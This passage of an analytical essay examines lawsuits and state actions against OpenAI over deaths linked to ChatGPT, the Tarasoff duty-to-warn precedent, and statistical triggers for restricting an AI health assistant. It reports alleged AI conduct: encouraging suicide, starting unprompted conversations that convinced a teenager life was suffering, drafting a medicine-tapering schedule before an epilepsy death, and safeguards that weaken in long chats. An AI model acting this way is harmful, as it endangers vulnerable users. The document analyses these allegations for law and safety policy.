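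The Raines also allege that OpenAI knew of a general weakness. They infer from its published scores that the company had tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with single questions, on which the model scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. In longer conversations, the model scored 73.5%. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post saying that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The post shows that the company knew of the problem by August 2025, but not that it knew before Adam died that April.

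OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court answer, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. The second point implies that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT, but the conversations could still have made the danger worse. The referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards worked, but they may also help the Raines show that its software had detected the danger.

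Later plaintiffs describe different failures. Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, who was 24. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), she alleges that Alice mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. The Raines, by contrast, accuse the company of ignoring alarms that its systems did raise. In October the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that philosophical conversations, which the chatbot began unprompted, convinced him that life was suffering. A filter that looks for explicit mentions of self-harm might miss such conversations. The group filed two other suits the same day for people who are recovering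 from psychosis that they say ChatGPT caused.

A San Francisco court is handling many of the cases together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion covering eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By 11 June, Carrier's lawyers put the number of coordinated suits at 18. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge in a separate federal case, Lyons v. OpenAI, refused in April to dismiss or pause the proceedings because he doubted that the state cases would resolve every issue. That ruling was procedural and did not address fault.

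OpenAI has changed its product since the Raines sued. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and the following month it retrained its default model. It says the version Alice Carrier used is no longer available. These changes may protect future users, but they do not establish that the earlier product was defective.

The closest real parallel to the health assistant is a lawsuit over the death of a woman with epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports her parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If that is true, OpenAI should first find out how many other people have asked for such a schedule and how the current model responds to those requests.

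### Florida's proceedings against OpenAI

In the cases Florida is pursuing, the alleged danger extended beyond the chatbot's users. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reported that prosecutors had entered more than 200 AI messages into evidence against the accused man, and gave his trial date as 19 October.

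Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) explained in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that anyone in Florida who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Its prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes, with the dates of any changes. Those records could show what the company told its staff to do with a warning. They would not prove guilt by themselves, because an accomplice must normally intend the crime to happen, and intent is harder to prove than awareness of a risk.

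On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts include negligence, public nuisance, fraudulent misrepresentation and violation of the state's unfair trade practices law. The state is suing on behalf of the public, most of whom are at worst statistical victims, but it uses the cases of Adam Raine and the university shooting to illustrate the danger.

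In early September, Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). On 28 September he asked a judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models until it adds further safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). The request is part of the June case (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

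Florida attributes the harm to existing models, so halting new ones is an odd remedy. If the next model would be safer, an order like this would keep people on the more dangerous version for longer. The order makes more sense if Florida can show that the fault lies in how OpenAI tests its models, since every new model would then have the same fault. Even then, the judge could forbid release rather than development, because a gunman could not get advice from a model available only inside the company.

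OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is not responsible for the shooting and only provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). It has answered private suits over the same attack in more detail, arguing in one that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also argues that ChatGPT is not a product, a position that conflicts with Conway's approach in Garcia. A widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

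### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's claim that it could not have known would be harder to make about the killings in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. DW reports that on 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, before taking her own life.

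In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that software had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for telling the police. The company confirmed to CP24 that staff had considered referring the account to the police (*ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to press reports summarised in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm suing OpenAI, so its account of the company's motives calls for some caution.

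This differs from the Raines' allegations because people, not just software, had assessed the danger. It also shows that a company can identify a possible attacker without identifying the victims. OpenAI had an account belonging to someone who might be dangerous, but nothing in O'Leary's letter suggests that it knew whom she might attack. The people she later killed were still statistical victims when the company made its decision.

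O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new rule, the company would refer the account to the police. OpenAI seems to have begun this change several months before the letter, and so before the attack. If so, the lesson for other developers is to apply a broader referral rule to old cases as well as new ones, because a review of banned accounts might have caught this one.

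OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

It is easy to write a rule that would have caught one known attacker. To judge whether the new rule is better, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI now refers and how many of their owners turn out to be dangerous.

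### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

American law has a famous precedent for a professional who learns of a planned killing. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents. Poddar killed her two months later.

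In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and wrote that confidentiality ends "where the public peril begins".

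The same court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened a particular child. The duty to warn therefore ends roughly where victims become statistical. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a Californian appeal court had refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a suicidal patient's parents, although therapists still owe their patients competent care. Even if Tarasoff applied to AI companies, it would not apply to the Raine case and probably not to Tumbler Ridge.

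There is still a good argument for extending it. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, so the company may be the only one able to prevent a death. It can end the conversation, close the account and preserve the evidence. OpenAI already reads some conversations to enforce its rules, so a referral would not be the first intrusion on the user's privacy. Federal law also allows communications companies to give the police the contents of messages in a life-threatening emergency, though it does not require them to.

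Privacy is the most obvious objection. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop discussing them if a stranger might read the conversation and call the police, and so lose whatever help the chatbot offered. Therapists made the same objection to Tarasoff, and there is some evidence for it. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and one comparison between states is not conclusive.

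False alarms are a greater problem for a chatbot than for a therapist with thirty patients. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and software detects 90 of them but wrongly flags one other user in 100,000:

90 real attackers + 10,000 false alarms = 10,090 flagged users

If the company sent every name to the police, fewer than one in 100 police visits would involve a real attacker. Suppose human reviewers first dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 80% of the real cases. The police would then receive 172 names, 72 of them real. Reviewers make the system workable, but they would also dismiss 18 real attackers the software had flagged, any of whom could carry out an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

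Mistaken police visits do harm. Edelson reports OpenAI's concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person, and some police visits to people in crisis have ended in shootings. A duty to call the police about everyone who shows signs of suicidal planning would mean more than a million calls a week, based on OpenAI's estimate of how common those signs are. A message, an offer of a helpline or an alert to a parent suits most of those cases better. Sending the health assistant's corrections to someone who turns out to be safe does little harm, so the threshold for a correction can be far lower than for a police referral.

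A duty that begins when a company learns of a danger gives the company a reason not to look for one. A developer that stopped scanning conversations could truthfully say it was unaware of any danger. American law has a similar gap because it requires online services to report images of child abuse that they find, but not to search for them. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring large chatbot companies to use reasonable detection methods and by protecting those that make referrals in good faith.

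A narrow duty to call the police seems justified when a trained reviewer concludes, or clearly should have concluded, that a user poses a serious danger to other people, even if nobody could name the victims. *Thompson* makes sense for warnings, because nobody can usefully warn a whole neighbourhood about an unnamed boy, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the police about a user whose name the company has.

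### Setting triggers before release

The managers' release record already lists evidence that would reverse the decision. They should also decide before release what each kind of evidence will lead them to do, and how quickly:

| Trigger | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One credible report of a death | Preserve the conversation, try to reproduce the answer and search for others who received it | Three days |
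| The same dangerous answer recurs, or nine deaths occur in a group where the estimate was five | Investigate fully and restrict answers on that subject | One week |
| Twelve deaths occur in that group, or its annual risk clearly exceeds 1 in 10,000 | Exclude the group, warn its members and inform the regulator | One day |
| Deaths caused probably exceed deaths prevented, or a widespread fatal fault is reasonably likely | Withdraw the assistant from everyone | Immediately |
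| One user appears to be following a dangerous answer | Contact that user | Minutes |

An engineer on duty should be able to restrict or withdraw the assistant without permission, but only the named executive should be able to restore it. A mistaken shutdown of a few hours does far less harm than a fatal fault that continues all weekend while staff look for a manager.

The figures of nine and twelve come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Suppose the managers had released the unrepaired assistant to everyone, including the 200,000 people who take both drugs. They would expect five deaths in that group each quarter. If the estimate is right, the chance of 12 or more is

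P(X ≥ 12) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁵5ᵏ/k!, for k from 0 to 11, ≈ 0.0055

or about 0.5%. That is not a 0.5% chance that the estimate is right. It means that a correct estimate would rarely produce a count that high, so the developer should look for another explanation. Twelve deaths a quarter is also an annual risk of about 1 in 4,200 for each member of the group, well over the British limit of 1 in 10,000. Allowing for chance, the true average could be as low as 6.2 a quarter, but even that would exceed the limit.

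A trigger of 12 would give few false alarms but miss many real problems. If the true average doubled to ten deaths a quarter, any one quarter would have only a 30% chance of reaching 12. A trigger of nine would detect the doubling 67% of the time, but would also go off in 7% of quarters when nothing had changed. That rate is acceptable for opening an investigation but too high for excluding 200,000 people. Even the higher trigger will produce false alarms if the developer monitors enough groups. With 20 groups that each average five deaths a quarter, the chance that at least one reaches 12 by luck in a given quarter is about 10%.

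To decide whether to withdraw the assistant from everyone, the developer should compare the expected deaths per day with and without it. With the high-risk group excluded, the assistant prevents about 0.33 more deaths a day than it causes. A hidden fault that killed 1,000 people in three months would kill about 11 a day. The developer should shut the assistant down while it investigates if it thinks the chance of such a fault is more than about 3%. It need not wait for proof, because an unnecessary two-day pause would lead to less than one additional expected death.

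The managers should also write down what would end a restriction. For people taking both drugs, that could be the 300,000 clean test questions needed to bound their risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. The developer can then readmit them and keep monitoring. A developer that has published its weights cannot take the action in the table's withdrawal row.

### Deaths that nobody reports

These calculations assume that the developer hears of every death, which it won't. It may have the conversation without knowing that the user has died. A family may not know that their relative used the assistant, or may have no access to the account. A doctor will record a heart attack but not the advice that delayed the ambulance. The Raines say that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched their son's devices.

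Harms also go unreported in medicine, despite decades of organised reporting. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The health assistant's managers assumed that families report one death in five, which would be more than three times the median reporting rate in those studies.

A trigger therefore has to use the expected number of reports, as the one in the managers' release record did. For the group taking both drugs, five deaths a quarter should produce one report. The chance of five reports would then be about 0.4%, slightly lower than the chance of 12 deaths with complete reporting. A manager who forgot that most deaths go unreported would compare five reports with the estimate of five deaths and conclude that nothing was wrong, when about 25 people had probably died. Twelve reports would suggest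 about 60 deaths.

Publicity changes the share of deaths that get reported. After Helen's family appears on television, other families may check old phones, and reports could triple even though the product is no more dangerous than before. For the same reason, the rising number of suits against OpenAI is poor evidence that the death rate is rising. Sorting reports by date of death helps distinguish the effect of publicity from a new fault, because publicity brings both old and new deaths to light, whereas a new fault produces a cluster of deaths after a particular update.

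The developer can also estimate how many deaths it has missed by comparing two separate sources. Suppose families report 12 deaths, a search of coroners' records finds 20, and four appear in both. The coroners' search found a third of the deaths that families reported. If it found the same share of all the others, the total is

12 × 20 / 4 = 60 deaths

This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that appearing in one source does not make a death more likely to appear in the other. Deaths that reach the news probably appear in both, which would make the estimate of 60 too low. The estimate is rough, but it includes people who will never be named in a report to the company because their families have never heard of the assistant.
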